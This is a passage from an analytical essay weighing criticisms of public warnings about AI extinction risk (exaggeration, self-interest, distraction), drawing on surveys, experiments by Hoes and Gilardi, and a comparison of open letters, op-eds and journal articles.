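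Probabilities cause a different kind of misunderstanding. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Hubinger may have reported his view honestly and still left readers thinking that he had calculated the risk.

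Franzen is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. That is a reasonable priority, but it does not show that Hubinger's estimate is too high.

Journals do not reliably filter out exaggeration either. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and got 233 results, which fell to 81 after they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers. At least two of them read each remaining paper. They had expected the databases' strict entry standards to ensure careful arguments, but found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

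Some of the papers assumed that machines would become conscious. Others gave precise numbers for events that nobody knows how to model. One suggested that a type of AI agent could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

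Bareis and colleagues do not count how many of the 81 papers made unsupported claims, so their review cannot show whether journals exaggerate less than open letters or op-eds. They also generally distrust numerical forecasts, although critics can check a forecast's assumptions when they are stated. Their paper says the program that mastered the board game Go was Aleph Alpha, which is a German AI company, instead of AlphaGo, and the referees evidently missed the mistake.

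Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a related complaint in a 2023 Scientific American opinion piece, arguing that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics who depend on industry money. One of their examples was a 155-page Microsoft preprint that claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output. A scientist who bases a warning on such a paper risks repeating a company's advertising. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence in this respect, because METR investigated it from outside OpenAI.

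### Self-interest

Some critics think AI companies' leaders signed the extinction statement because it was good for business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract customers and investors. The columnist Brian Merchant had already argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Sam Altman's marketing strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the executives were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back!". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

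The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a plan to shape regulation. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity was connected to executives' calls for new rules. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then helped write it. The centre did not immediately answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about its funding.

The critics disagree about what the companies want. Kantrowitz thought they were seeking regulation, but the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk weakens the case for it. Both could be right if the companies want rules that are mild enough for them to accept but expensive enough to keep out smaller rivals. Records of their lobbying would be better evidence of this than their signatures on a one-sentence statement that proposes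 no rules.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful criticism in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. If they are right, a statement that names AI as the danger draws attention away from the executives who signed it, even if they were all sincere.

LeCun gave an unexpected reply to the marketing charge when he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public and harms the industry. He thinks Dario Amodei is "deluded", not cynical. LeCun was starting an AI company, AMI Labs, so he also stood to lose commercially if the public turned against AI.

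Many signatories of the extinction statement had no AI company to promote. The Center for AI Safety listed philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists among them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and people from civil society did not share the executives' possible motives. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not from a neutral party, but this point is easy to check against the list of names. The range of signatories shows that the industry did not invent the fear of extinction, but it cannot show why Altman signed.

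Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that such warnings attract investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about AI and the rise in generative AI funding, which grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion.

The pause letter faced a similar charge because of Elon Musk, who signed it and whose foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. After the letter came out, there were reports that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Tegmark said that Musk did not help draft the letter and that it was not about one company. But a letter can help a company's rivals even if they did not help write it.

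Later letters are harder to explain as marketing for the industry. The superintelligence statement called for a ban on something the leading companies were trying to build, and the containment letter called voluntary commitments inadequate. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Kantrowitz had suspected in 2023 of helping the executives, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against one of those executives.

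In October 2026 Jordan suggested a newer motive, which is that once an AI company sells shares to the public, it can excuse missed financial targets by saying it was busy saving humanity. He called the companies' talk of slowing down "theater". He was also suspicious of young employees who resign in protest, saying they know they will get attention and already have their stock options. This reasoning treats a warning as selfish whether it comes from an executive who stays or a researcher who resigns, so it cannot help to identify who is sincere.

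A self-interested warning can still be true, as when a locksmith who profits from replacing locks correctly tells a customer that a lock is weak. An author's interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, especially when readers cannot check the warning themselves.

### Distraction

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk makes people care less about the harms AI causes now. Nature's 2023 editorial made this charge, as did Baker, who listed algorithmic bias, exploitation of workers, data theft and heavy use of resources among the neglected harms.

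Swoboda and colleagues turned the charge into a formal argument. In their version, warnings about existential risk increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, help companies focus public debate on the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The conclusion is that, if all this happens, the warnings distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings had caused the increase in investment, and added that more money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

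Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the charge that concerns public opinion. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom could take part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

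Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

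Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They had 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance, so they also reported figures corrected for this. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
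|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
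| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, although the evidence was weaker when the third study measured this worry on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

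The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is the best evidence for distraction. It did not recur in the larger third study, whose published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. This average is only a rough guide because the questions were asked slightly differently in the two studies, but it suggests that any such effect is small.

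In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. Her conclusion was suitably limited, because the experiments measured opinions after a few headlines rather than years of news coverage. All three experiments also took place before the break-ins of 2026.

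The bigger limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi added headlines about catastrophe without removing any about present harms. Front-page space is limited, so a newspaper's story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, which readers then never see. Research funders also have fixed budgets, and a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for other subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open questions about institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

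Bareis and colleagues give examples of political influence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. The bill took up legislators' time, but nobody knows whether they would otherwise have spent it on present harms.

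Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after focusing on AI safety at earlier conferences. Researchers could use this change to test the charge that warnings about extinction distract officials from present harms. The charge would gain support if officials did more about those harms once they stopped discussing extinction, and would look weaker if they did less about AI risks of every kind.

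Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Outside audits, for example, could find biased decisions as well as dangerous abilities. Dori-Hacohen studies how present-day AI could worsen existential threats. Popular Science quoted Hendrycks as saying that it would be reckless to ignore present harms, and also reckless to attend only to them. *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to spend some time on extinction, but it does not establish how much.

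### Which publications are most exposed

The rankings below are judgements based on these cases, not measurements.

| Charge | Most exposed | In between | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of evidence | Signature letter | Op-ed | Journal opinion article |
| Exaggeration | Op-ed | Signature letter | Journal opinion article |
| Self-interest | Signature letter | Op-ed | Journal opinion article |
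| Distraction | Signature letter | Journal opinion article | Op-ed |

A long open letter is the most likely to misuse evidence, because no referee checks it and most signatories have no say in its references. The extinction statement avoided this problem by citing nothing. An op-ed has no referee either, but its author chose the sources and should know them. A journal article usually cites far more research, which creates more chances for error, but its authors and editors have more time to find mistakes.

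Op-eds are the most open to the charge of exaggeration because one author can make a prediction that no group would approve. Yudkowsky's op-ed drew laughter at the White House. Open letters need wording that many people will sign, so they usually leave out the boldest predictions, though the pause letter still asked whether nonhuman minds might replace humanity. Bengio and colleagues changed "will" to "may soon" before their article appeared in Science. The review by Bareis and colleagues gives reason to doubt that every journal article is so careful.

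Open letters are most vulnerable to the charge of self-interest when company leaders sign them, because one famous executive can attract more suspicion than many professors can dispel. Signatories' motives also vary, and the list of names does not reveal them. An op-ed raises questions about only one person's interests, but readers may not learn what those interests are. Journals often print authors' competing interests, which invites questions but makes it harder to accuse anyone of hiding something.

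The three formats are hardest to rank on the charge that they distract from AI's present harms. Open letters are written to get the widest news coverage, and a one-sentence statement about extinction has no room to discuss those harms. The longer Science article mentions social injustice and surveillance, but it also calls for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, so it competes directly for money. An op-ed usually competes only for a day's space on a page. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also defend op-eds better than the other formats, because they tested newspaper-style texts on ordinary readers.
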